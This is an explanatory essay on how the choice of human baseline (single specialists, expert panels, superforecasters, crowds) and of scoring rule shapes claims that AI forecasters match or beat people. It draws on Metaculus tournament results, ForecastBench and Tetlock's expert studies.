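# Choosing the human baseline for claims that AI has superhuman judgement on contested questions

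## What a claim of superhuman judgement says, and how judgement is scored

In AI research, a system is superhuman at a task when it does the task better than people do. The word has a fairly clear meaning in games. When IBM's Deep Blue played chess against Garry Kasparov, it faced one of the best players alive, both sides followed the same rules, and anyone could see the result. Judgement, the ability to reach a sound answer from incomplete evidence, is harder to compare. It matters most on contested questions, which are questions of public interest on which informed people, including the relevant experts, give materially different answers. No one is the recognised best at answering such questions, so whoever tests an AI system on them has to choose a human baseline, meaning the people whose answers the system is compared with and the way of combining those answers.

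Two reports from late 2026 show how much the choice of human baseline matters. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, put AI forecasters level with or ahead of "top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions. Part of the support came from the Metaculus Cup, an open contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, which an AI won in September against hundreds of entrants (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). On 1 December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects and pays for their strong records on the platform, had finished slightly ahead of a team of the ten best bots. Both reports can be true, because beating everyone who enters an open contest is different from beating a team of ten selected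 professionals.

### What a complete claim names

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term. It stops being vague once the person making the claim names the people the AI was compared with, the questions, the conditions under which each side answered, and the size of the AI's lead.

In the past, researchers often called systems superhuman with little attention to which people they were using for comparison. Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that on many standard tests of language models, "superhuman" has meant passing the average human accuracy. Atari video games, which researchers often used for testing in the 2010s, show how far a human baseline can be below the best human performance. Scores were put on a scale where random play was 0% and the human baseline, usually a beginner, was 100%. Rainbow,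 a prominent game-playing system, had a median score of 200%, apparently twice human level. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put human world records on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400%.

A lead on one set of questions need not carry over to another. According to *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, GPT-4's high marks on the bar exam don't show that it could practise law, because the exam is a good sign of legal ability only in humans. A subtler version of this problem arises in forecasting. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scores AI systems and people on their predictions of future events. Some of its questions come from templates applied to public data series ("will the number of protests in Niger rise by at least 10%?"), and others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The people include superforecasters, generalists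 with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026, the benchmark's operators wrote in a Forecasting Research Institute post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that AI had matched the superforecasters on the data questions in May, but that a system had only now ranked above them on the market questions. They regard the market questions as in some ways the better test, because the data questions involve looking up figures and working out base rates, which suits language models especially well.

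The conditions of a comparison are the time, information, pay and instructions that each side had. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, re-examined the human scores behind several celebrated machine victories on language-understanding tests. For one reading test, the organisers had asked crowdworkers to spend a minute on each question, at $10.50 an hour; another test paid $3.60 an hour. On one yes-or-no task, people answered about 3% of the items that the machines answered. The ForecastBench comparison has a different weakness, which its operators acknowledge. They last collected superforecasts in 2024 and use statistical extrapolation to compare them with later machine forecasts. Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters and so has an obvious stake in the matter, calls this "a snapshot, not a live competitor" in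 its reply, *Not So Fast*. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because these data don't show how the same people would have done on the 2026 questions.

The last part of the claim is the size of the lead, which means little without some measure of chance. Wilson's Pro Forecasters led by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's head-to-head score, where zero means equal. The p-value was 0.935, so if the two teams had been equally good, luck would have produced a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. For the leading system on ForecastBench, from the firm Cassi AI, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a one-sided p-value of 0.41 and describes the result as parity rather than victory. Even "parity" slightly overstates the result, since a test that is too small or too noisy can miss a real difference. An evaluator who wants to claim equality should set a parity margin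 before the test, which is the largest difference in score that will count as equal.

Stated in full, the July result is roughly that a system that searches for current information and combines several models forecast about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench's questions. The operators extrapolated the superforecasters' accuracy from 2024, and the remaining gap was within the range of chance. This is clumsier than the title of Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published the same month, but a reader can check it. Some reporting standards already call for this kind of detail. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, a developer who cites a human baseline states how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, how long they had, and any important difference between their test and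 the AI's.

### Four kinds of contested question

What counts as a good answer depends on how, and whether, the world will ever supply one.

Some disputes end within weeks or months. For example, entrants in the Metaculus Cup had to predict whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres by September. The organisers set a rule for deciding the answer, and once the date passes, the question is called "resolved". Most published comparisons of AI and human judgement use resolved questions because they are by far the easiest to score.

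For other questions, the outcome is decades away or depends on a condition that may never be met. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecaster that gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Its answer noted that the country lacks routine surveillance of colds, so even a real fall might be hard to verify. A conditional question asks how one event would change the chances of another. The example in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* is whether a Democratic election victory would make a stock market crash more or less likely. If the Democrats lose, the question has no outcome. Even if they win, we can't observe what the market would have done if they had lost.

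Other contested questions are factual disputes about things that have already happened. Governments have raised minimum wages many times, and economists still disagree about how many jobs the increases eliminated. The true effect is a matter of fact, but no future announcement will reveal it. Economists have to infer it by comparing places or groups of workers, and much of their disagreement is about which comparison to trust. An evaluator therefore needs some other answer key (whatever the evaluation treats as correct), such as a later and better study or the majority view of experts, though each has its own problems.

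Finally, some questions depend partly on values. Suppose two people agree that a higher minimum wage would eliminate 10,000 jobs and raise the pay of a million workers. They can still disagree about whether the government should raise it, because they weigh the losses against the gains differently. An evaluator can score a forecast of the two figures, but there is no score for the weighing that both people would have to accept. Public controversies usually contain several of these kinds of question, so a claim that an AI is "superhuman on the minimum wage" could be true of its forecasts, doubtful for its reading of past evidence and close to meaningless for its choice of policy.

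### Four candidate baselines

A specialist is one person with recognised training or experience in the subject, such as a labour economist for the minimum wage or a virologist for the common cold. Officials and journalists often consult such a person, so comparing an AI system with a specialist helps to show whether they could consult the system instead.

An expert panel combines several specialists' answers into one, by averaging them, giving some members' answers more weight, or having the members talk until they settle on a joint view. Combining answers tends to cancel individual errors, so a panel is normally harder to beat than its typical member.

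Superforecasters, in the strict sense, are people whom the Good Judgment Project or its successor company identified for their record of accurate predictions. They are generalists, and evaluators commonly use the median of a group's forecasts. Metaculus's Pro Forecasters do similar work, but a different organisation chose them on a different record, so an AI's result against one group doesn't establish how it compares with the other.

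Traders on a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and sells for 30 cents, observers read the price as a probability of about 30%. Traders don't have to be experts, and some firms now let AI systems bet.

### The Brier score

When a question resolves, an evaluator can compare the stated probability with what happened. The commonest way goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Write $f_i$ for the probability that a forecaster gives to event $i$, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Over $N$ events the Brier score is

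$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2 .$$

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Take two invented forecasters, Ruth and Tomas, and three events.

| Event | Happened? | Ruth | Her squared error | Tomas | His squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The central bank cuts rates in March | Yes (1) | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
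| Parliament passes the housing bill by June | No (0) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| The ceasefire holds until July | No (0) | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.23 | | 0.18 |

Ruth was closer to the truth on two of the three events but still got the worse score. Squaring the errors penalizes a confident miss heavily, and hers raised her score almost to 0.25, which a person who knows nothing would get by answering 50% every time. If the ceasefire had held, she would have scored 0.03 and Tomas 0.11. One event decides the ranking here, which is why serious comparisons use hundreds of questions.

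Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scale runs from 0 to 2, and a yes-or-no forecast scores exactly twice what it would on the 0-to-1 version. Karger and colleagues use the 0-to-1 version, as do most current AI comparisons. Comparing an old figure with a new one therefore requires checking which scale each uses.

### Calibration and discrimination

The Brier score combines two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities match the frequencies, so that about 70% of all the events given a 70% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

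Neither calibration nor discrimination guarantees the other. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and earns a Brier score of 0.21. A colleague says 60% on five of the days, three of which turn out wet, and 0% on the other five, which all stay dry. She is equally well calibrated, but she also separates the days when rain is possible from the dry ones, so she earns a better score of 0.12. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the goal of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp, or as far from hedging, as calibration allows.

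A series of 85 real rain forecasts in Brier's paper has the opposite failing. Rain followed 7% of the time when the forecast chance was below 20%, but only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasts discriminated between wet and dry periods but overstated the chance of rain. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale, and such overconfidence is fairly easy to repair by reading "80% or more" as "about 50%". Relabelling the numbers can't fix poor discrimination, because it adds no knowledge of which days will be wet.

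### Why a scoring rule should be proper

A badly chosen score can reward people for misreporting what they think. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example in which forecasters predict whether a fair die will land on six, and their score is the probability they gave to whatever happened, so higher is better. On average, a forecaster who reports the true probability of about 17% scores 0.72, but would score 0.80 by reporting 5%. A developer who tunes an AI system to that score will get exaggerated forecasts.

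A scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect to do better by stating a probability other than the one they believe, and strictly proper if every other statement makes the expected score worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ but states $f$. With probability $p$ the event happens and the penalty is $(1-f)^2$; otherwise it is $f^2$. The expected penalty is

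$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the forecaster can't change it. The other term is zero when $f = p$ and positive otherwise. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to win by putting down only zeros and ones is "fooling nobody but himself". Someone who believes 80% expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 80%, 0.17 for saying 90%, and 0.20 for saying 100%.

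The guarantee applies to the average score. A forecaster who cares only about finishing first may still benefit from gambling on extreme forecasts, particularly when there are few questions. Metaculus describes its tournament scoring as "essentially proper" only if the number of independent questions is large enough.

### Scores that compare forecasters on the same questions

A Brier score of 0.10 can be good or poor, depending on the questions, because some outcomes, such as a dry day in the Sahara, are easy to predict. Weather forecasters therefore separate accuracy from skill, which the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of meteorologists, defines as accuracy relative to some reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Brier's paper includes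 ten rain forecasts that score 0.095 on the modern scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21. The forecaster removed about 55% of that reference forecast's error, which is more informative than the score of 0.095 alone.

A relative score compares a forecaster with other forecasters. Metaculus's Peer score is based on the logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The Peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. Ruth gains 25 points over Tomas on the interest rate cut and 13 on the housing bill, then loses 69 on the ceasefire. Her average is about −10 and his is about +10. A hard question lowers both forecasters' logarithmic scores, so its difficulty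 largely cancels out when they are compared. The head-to-head score between Pro Forecasters and bots can be interpreted only because of this.

*Scoring Rules*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, warns that scoring people relative to the community average encourages them to answer only where they think they know more than the community. ForecastBench prevents this by requiring every AI system to answer every question. If a system leaves a question blank, the operators enter 50% for a data question and the crowd's forecast for a market question.

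A relative score also depends on how strong the competition is. The same forecasts may earn +10 against a weak field and −10 against a strong one. Cassi AI's system outranked the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions, but Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that no forecaster there had reliably beaten the market price supplied with the question.

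## How the choice of baseline changes the verdict

An AI that beats one specialist can lose to a panel of ten, even if none of the ten is individually better than that specialist. Combining people's answers improves them by an amount that depends on how much the people disagree. Experts disagree a lot on contested questions, so the choice between a single person and a group matters more there than on questions where experts mostly agree.

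### Why pooled answers are harder to beat

Suppose that $n$ people give probabilities $f_1, \dots, f_n$ for an event. Write $\bar f$ for the average of those probabilities and, as in the Brier score, $o$ for the outcome (1 or 0). Each person's error is the gap between that person and the group's average, plus the gap between the average and the outcome:

$$f_i - o = (f_i - \bar f) + (\bar f - o).$$

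Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squares plus a cross term, $2(f_i - \bar f)(\bar f - o)$. Across the whole group the cross terms add up to zero, because the forecasts above the average exactly balance those below it. Averaging over everyone and rearranging leaves

$$(\bar f - o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - \bar f)^2 .$$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the members' forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts. A variance is never negative, so the average forecast can't score worse than the members do on average. This holds on every question, whatever the outcome, even if the members aren't independent, unbiased or competent.

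Take five invented specialists and an AI system that all forecast the same event.

| Forecaster | Probability | Squared error if the event happens | Squared error if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 0.20 | 0.640 | 0.040 |
| Specialist B | 0.40 | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| Specialist C | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.360 |
| Specialist D | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.640 |
| Specialist E | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.810 |
| Average of the five scores | | 0.242 | 0.402 |
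| Panel (mean forecast) | 0.58 | 0.176 | 0.336 |
| AI system | 0.55 | 0.203 | 0.303 |

If the event happens, the AI's developer can truthfully say that the AI beat the average specialist, 0.203 to 0.242, and a critic can truthfully say that it lost to the panel and to three of the panel's five members. If the event doesn't happen, the AI also beats the panel, which is another reason not to judge any forecaster on a single question.

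The panel's advantage over its average member is about 0.066 in both columns, because it equals the variance of the forecasts, which doesn't depend on the outcome. Over any series of questions, an AI exactly as accurate as the average specialist will therefore lose to the panel by the average variance of the specialists' forecasts. If all five specialists had said 0.58, the variance would have been zero and the panel would have scored the same as each of them.

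The identity compares the panel with its average member, and individual members may still beat the panel. Specialists C, D and E all do when the event happens. But some member is usually closer than the panel on any one question, often a different member each time. A member beats the panel over a long series only if their mean score is better than the average member's by more than the variance.

Many evaluators combine forecasts with the median, which is less sensitive to one extreme answer than the mean. But the median forecast, unlike the mean, can have a worse Brier score than the forecasters have on average. If three people give probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and the event happens, the median forecast scores 0.81, while the three people's scores average 0.54 (lower is better).

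### Shared errors limit the gain

Adding people to a panel improves it only up to a point, because people make some of the same mistakes. Economists who trained on the same textbooks and read the same data release tend to be wrong in the same direction.

To see how much this matters, think of a forecaster's error as the distance between the stated probability and the best probability that the evidence would support. Suppose that each person's error averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two people's errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum of $n$ errors is made up of $n$ individual variances, each $\sigma^2$, and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ turns the sum into a mean:

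$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. The table gives the remaining error variance as a fraction of one person's.

| People pooled | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
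| No limit | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten people's judgements cuts the error variance to 0.37σ², and adding more people can't get it below 0.3σ². Going from one person to ten reduces the variance far more than going from ten to a hundred, so an AI that beats a panel of a hundred economists hasn't achieved much more than one that beats a panel of ten equally good ones. An evaluator who wants a tougher baseline would do better to look for specialists who work from different evidence or belong to different schools.

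The formula assumes that forecasters' errors average zero and that all forecasters are equally good. If the whole profession leans the same way, for example by expecting recessions too often, the errors don't average zero, and pooling doesn't remove this shared bias. If forecasters differ in skill, adding weak ones to a strong panel can make its forecasts worse.

### Ten Pro Forecasters against ten bots

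Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments compare the pooled forecasts of AI systems, or "bots", with those of ten Pro Forecasters. The bots answer questions whose outcomes will be known within months, and the Pros answer a random sample of the same questions. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) covers the Spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions and the Pros answered 99 of them. The questions included whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March and what petrol would cost in the United States in April.

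For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus took the median of each team's forecasts. It also used the median for multiple-choice questions, rescaled so that the probabilities added up to 100%, and for numeric questions it averaged each team's probability distributions. The ten Pros could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in the comments, which may have made their errors more alike but also gave them a chance to catch each other's mistakes. The bots couldn't see the Pros' answers.

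The head-to-head score works like the Peer score but compares only the two teams. A score of −20 on every question would mean that the bots put about 18% less probability on the actual outcome than the Pros did. A score of −1.25 on every question would mean they put about 1% less.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pro team | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
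| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero (two-sided p = 0.935) |

The Pros have finished ahead every time, but their lead in 2026 was too small to distinguish from luck. For Spring, Metaculus gives a one-sided p-value of 0.247, or about 0.49 on the two-sided basis Wilson uses for Summer. Metaculus also warns against reading the Spring result as a tie, and its interval runs from a bot lead of more than two points to a Pro lead of nearly five. An evaluator could call the teams equal if they had set a parity margin of five points beforehand, but not if they had set it at three.

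In Spring the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. If the two teams had been equally likely to win each question, the Pros would have won that large a share in fewer than one in a hundred tournaments. So there is fairly good evidence that the Pro team was closer to the truth more often, but no good evidence that it was more accurate on average. A user for whom a single large error would be serious should give more weight to the average.

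The trend is harder to read than the last two rows suggest. From 2024 to mid-2025, the bots held steady or lost ground against the Pros, though they probably improved relative to earlier bots. A simple bot that Metaculus ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o finished 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024 and 82nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, as entrants with newer models overtook it. This suggests that the field got stronger, although the comparison is imperfect because Metaculus changed the bot's news source and adjusted its prompt along the way.

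Metaculus offers two explanations. The 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and the bots did badly on the multiple-choice and numeric questions introduced in 2025. The Pros may also have got better. They had been practising as a team and had better AI tools for their research, though the Pros Metaculus asked credited learning from each other more. A human baseline can therefore become harder to beat even if it includes the same people every season.

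Then the gap almost disappeared. The intervals for the second quarter of 2025 and Spring 2026 are so far apart that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The bots improved on every type of question and came out ahead by 3.47 points on the numeric ones, although there were only 27 of those. There has been no clear change since then. The bot team gained about one point between Spring and Summer, but Wilson reports a p-value of 0.784 for the change, so it would be a mistake to extend the line from −20 through −1.25 and predict a large bot lead next season.

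### How Metaculus chose the ten bots

"The top ten bots" could mean the ten that did best on the questions used for the comparison. This would be unfair to the Pros, because with 173 entrants, some mediocre bots will do well by luck on any 99 questions, and picking the winners afterwards would make that luck look like skill.

Metaculus avoids this by choosing the bot team using only questions that the Pros didn't answer. In Spring, it ranked the bots on those questions, 198 of which counted, by the sum of their scores relative to the other bots. The top ten became the team. This works as a qualifying round, and the Pros had also qualified on earlier questions.

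The rule changed two of the ten bots selected. Ranked on all 297 questions, the top ten would have included cassi and jonahSingerbot, which finished among the six best bots on the 99 shared questions. Ranked on the qualifying questions alone, their places went to laertes and nostreambot, neither of which reached the top 20 when bots and Pros were ranked together on the shared questions. Letting the shared questions influence the selection would have replaced two weaker performers with two stronger ones, based on results that nobody could have known before the comparison.

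The bots still have one advantage, because Metaculus chose the Pros before the season began, whereas the ten bots qualified on questions from the same months as the comparison. Someone who wanted a forecast in January couldn't have known which ten to ask. The result shows how well a good selection of bots could do, but a customer choosing from the previous season's table might have done worse.

A team of all the bots does much worse than a small team of the best ones. In Summer, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. In Spring, the best-qualified bot scored −4.51 on its own, and teams of two to ten scored around −2, with no reliable difference between the sizes. Scores fell as the team grew beyond ten and levelled off at around fifty bots.

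Correlated error would explain why the gain from pooling ran out so quickly. In a survey of the Spring entrants, each of the ten best-placed respondents from outside Metaculus reported using a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-5 family in the final forecast. Bots built on such closely related models are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Correlation can stop a larger team from improving but can't make it worse, so the later decline must have another cause, probably that the larger teams included less skilled bots. The field includes dozens of simple bots that Metaculus runs to compare models, some of them old.

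Large human crowds can do much better than this. The Metaculus community prediction, a median of all users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones, has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. So readers can't tell from the term "the crowd" alone whether a baseline is demanding or weak.

Comparing the same AI systems with different groups of people has produced different verdicts. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), language models appeared to beat the human crowd but fell significantly short of a group of expert forecasters. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass its broader community by April 2026 and the Pro Forecasters by mid-2027, more than a year later.

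The choice of AI system matters just as much as the choice of human baseline. According to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, the mid-2027 projection extends the trend for models that Metaculus runs with a single standard prompt. The team that came within 1.25 points of the Pros in Spring was made up of the best systems from outside developers, which had their own research tools and often used several models each. Its near-parity in early 2026 therefore doesn't show that the projection for simpler bots was wrong.

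### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus holds its open contest, the Metaculus Cup, once a season. Astral Codex Ten reports that people took the top two places in the Spring 2026 Cup and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third. A bot won for the first time in the Summer Cup, and other bots came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning bot alone and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours on it.

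This result was impressive but is easy to misread. The paper points out that entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, and that the questions cover only about four months. A Cup has about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who comes first. The newsletter Telling the Future, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), compared recent Cup results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests, even though its author works with Preseen and had good reason to present the results more favourably.

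The bigger problem is that how much it means to beat "hundreds of entrants" depends on how many questions those entrants forecast on. Metaculus enters some of its own simple bots in the Cup, and the review of its research gives the bots' ranks both among all participants and among those who forecast on more than 75% of the questions.

| Cup | Rank among all entrants | Rank among those who answered most questions |
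|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In Spring 2026 the bot ranked in the top 3% of all entrants but in the bottom half of the 54 who answered most of the questions. It was 33rd in both rankings, because all 32 competitors who beat it were among those 54 and none were among the other 1,076 entrants.

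Those 1,076 weren't necessarily poor forecasters. The Cup rewards entrants for being close to the truth for as long as possible, and points add up across questions. Someone who makes three excellent forecasts in the first week and then loses interest can't finish near the top, whereas a bot keeps forecasting. Persistence is an advantage in a system meant for everyday use, but it is different from judgement, and a rank among all entrants reflects both. The rank among regular participants is a better guide to accuracy, though even there the bot may have gained by answering more questions than some of its rivals.

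This detracts little from the Summer winner's result, because it also finished ahead of everyone who took part throughout. The ranks in the table belong to simple bots, and Preseen's system came third in the Cup where Metaculus's came 33rd. But a claim that an AI "beat 97% of human forecasters" in an open contest is hard to judge without knowing how many of them were still playing at the end.

### One model against a crowd

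Some critics think it is unfair to compare an AI with a pooled human answer. A reader who posts as "aog" objected that the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* (2025), an update on its ForecastBench comparison, set a single model's forecast against the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The median of a crowd is typically more accurate than any particular member. The reader argued that it would be fairer to compare one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters.

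The error identity supports the premise. A single model as good as the average superforecaster would score worse than the mean of the group's forecasts, and calling it a worse forecaster than "superforecasters" would be misleading. The objection is correct if the claim is about individual ability.

Most people who ask for a forecast, however, want the best answer they can get, regardless of how many people produced it. If ten forecasters together are more accurate than an AI, a finance ministry that wants to know the chance of a recession should ask the ten. Limiting the human side to one person would make the AI look better without making its answer more useful. For the same reason, the AI side should be allowed to combine any number of models.

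What counts as the best available answer depends on how much time and money the user has. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A ministry can wait for the panel, but for a journalist with a deadline this afternoon, the realistic human alternative may be a phone call to one specialist. In that case, comparing the AI with a single specialist is also the practical choice.

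It is also hard to say what counts as "one model", so matching the headcounts doesn't by itself make a comparison equal. Metaculus's simple bots make five forecasts with the same model on each question and submit a combination of them. Many of the stronger bots combine models from different companies. Five runs of one model aren't quite equivalent to one person making one guess, but they aren't equivalent to five people either, because they have the same training and will repeat many of the same errors. This means ρ is probably high and averaging them probably helps little.

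FutureEval reports individual results alongside the team scores, which partly answers the question of how the best AI compares with the best individual person. All ten Pros outranked every bot in the second quarter of 2025, nine did in Spring 2026, and four did in Summer. The best bot in Summer therefore finished fifth, ahead of six Pros. One could say that it had passed the human baseline if that baseline is the typical Pro Forecaster, but not if it is the best Pro.

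These individual rankings are less reliable than the team scores. Metaculus cautions that luck is more likely to put someone in the wrong place when there are more competitors, and the 274 bots in Summer had far more chances of a lucky season than the ten Pros. The scoring method can also change the order. Metaculus ranks individuals by total points, which favours those who answer every question. In Spring, a Preseen bot that answered only 71 of the 99 shared questions came 15th by total points, but its average score per question was 23.16 (95% interval 11 to 35), higher than that of six of the ten Pros.

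## Specialists as the baseline, singly and in panels

Ministers, courts and patients often consult one specialist at a time, so a single specialist is the most realistic human baseline for many uses of AI.

Specialists should also be hard to beat, because they know mechanisms that generalists miss. Someone who has worked on drug approvals knows that a failed factory inspection can delay a medicine with excellent trial results. A generalist who has read only the trial results will expect approval too soon.

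In *Experts*, a philosophy paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and what leading researchers make of it but may still reach the wrong answer. Two economists who contradict each other about the minimum wage can both be experts in the weaker sense, though at most one is right. Recognised expertise therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, so researchers have had to measure how accurate specialists are.

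### Tetlock's study of expert forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from specialists in politics and economics, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The project gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). The typical participant had a doctorate and 12 years' experience, according to Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Each question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them.

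The experts barely did better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. They did worse than a simple rule that predicted the recent past would continue, and far worse than a more elaborate statistical model. Experience made no difference to their accuracy, and they did no better in their own fields than outside them.

Collins points out that people who repeat these findings usually leave out the Berkeley undergraduates, who also answered the questions and did much worse than the experts. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance. Tetlock's results fit the claim about chance fairly well but count against the claim about novices.

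The test may have been too hard on the experts. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that difficult questions with only three possible answers make guessing look good, because experts get no credit for ruling out extreme outcomes. Tetlock and colleagues say the study wasn't designed to bring out people's best performance. Tetlock had promised participants anonymity to persuade wary professionals to take part, so nobody's public reputation depended on the results. A minister's adviser has more reason to be careful, and may spend days on a question that a participant answered in minutes. Still, low effort doesn't easily explain why specialists gained nothing from working in their own fields, where they should already have had the relevant knowledge.

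One of Tetlock's exercises suggests that knowledge of mechanisms can make experts' judgement worse. He asked experts whether Canada would break up, then asked them again with the question divided into many detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. The probabilities should have added up to 1. They did in the simple version, but in the detailed version they averaged a total of 1.58. Each scenario sounded plausible to someone who could see how it might come about. The experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many small ideas and are usually the better forecasters, were affected most, with probabilities that added up to 2.09. "Hedgehogs", who explain events with one big idea, were less affected.

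These findings make a single specialist a weak baseline for short-range political and economic forecasts. An AI system that beats one may still do no better than a rule that always predicts "no change", which an evaluator can check by scoring that rule on the same questions.

### Specialists against practised forecasters

Tetlock's book doesn't show that talented generalists match or beat experts, though it also has a reputation for doing so. The people he compared with specialists in each area were mostly specialists in other areas. He called them "dilettantes" and didn't define the word until the last appendix. Leech and Yagudin (2022) looked for direct evidence in their review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, where one of them makes this correction.

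The two reviewers were 99% confident that good forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. They found surprisingly few studies that compared forecasters with experts, and thought poorly of the analysis and transparency in most of those. Some studies used experts who had aims other than accuracy, and others had too few experts to form a good panel. The study they rated best found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and it found an advantage of about 3% for the forecasters.

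The review also examined a popular claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than American intelligence analysts with access to secret information. The claim came from a study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which compared an internal prediction market for analysts with the Good Judgment Project's best method of pooling forecasts. That method gave more weight to forecasters with better records, then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. Its error was about 35% lower than that of the analysts' market. But when the Project's forecasters traded on a prediction market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts. As Leech and Yagudin conclude, much of the gap probably came from how the Project combined the forecasts, so it is weak evidence about which group forecast better.

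The study also didn't test the superforecasters alone, since the winning method used thousands of ordinary forecasters as well. Good Judgment has acknowledged that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. The analysts, too, may have been forecasting outside their specialties. They chose which questions to answer, and a reader of the review pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

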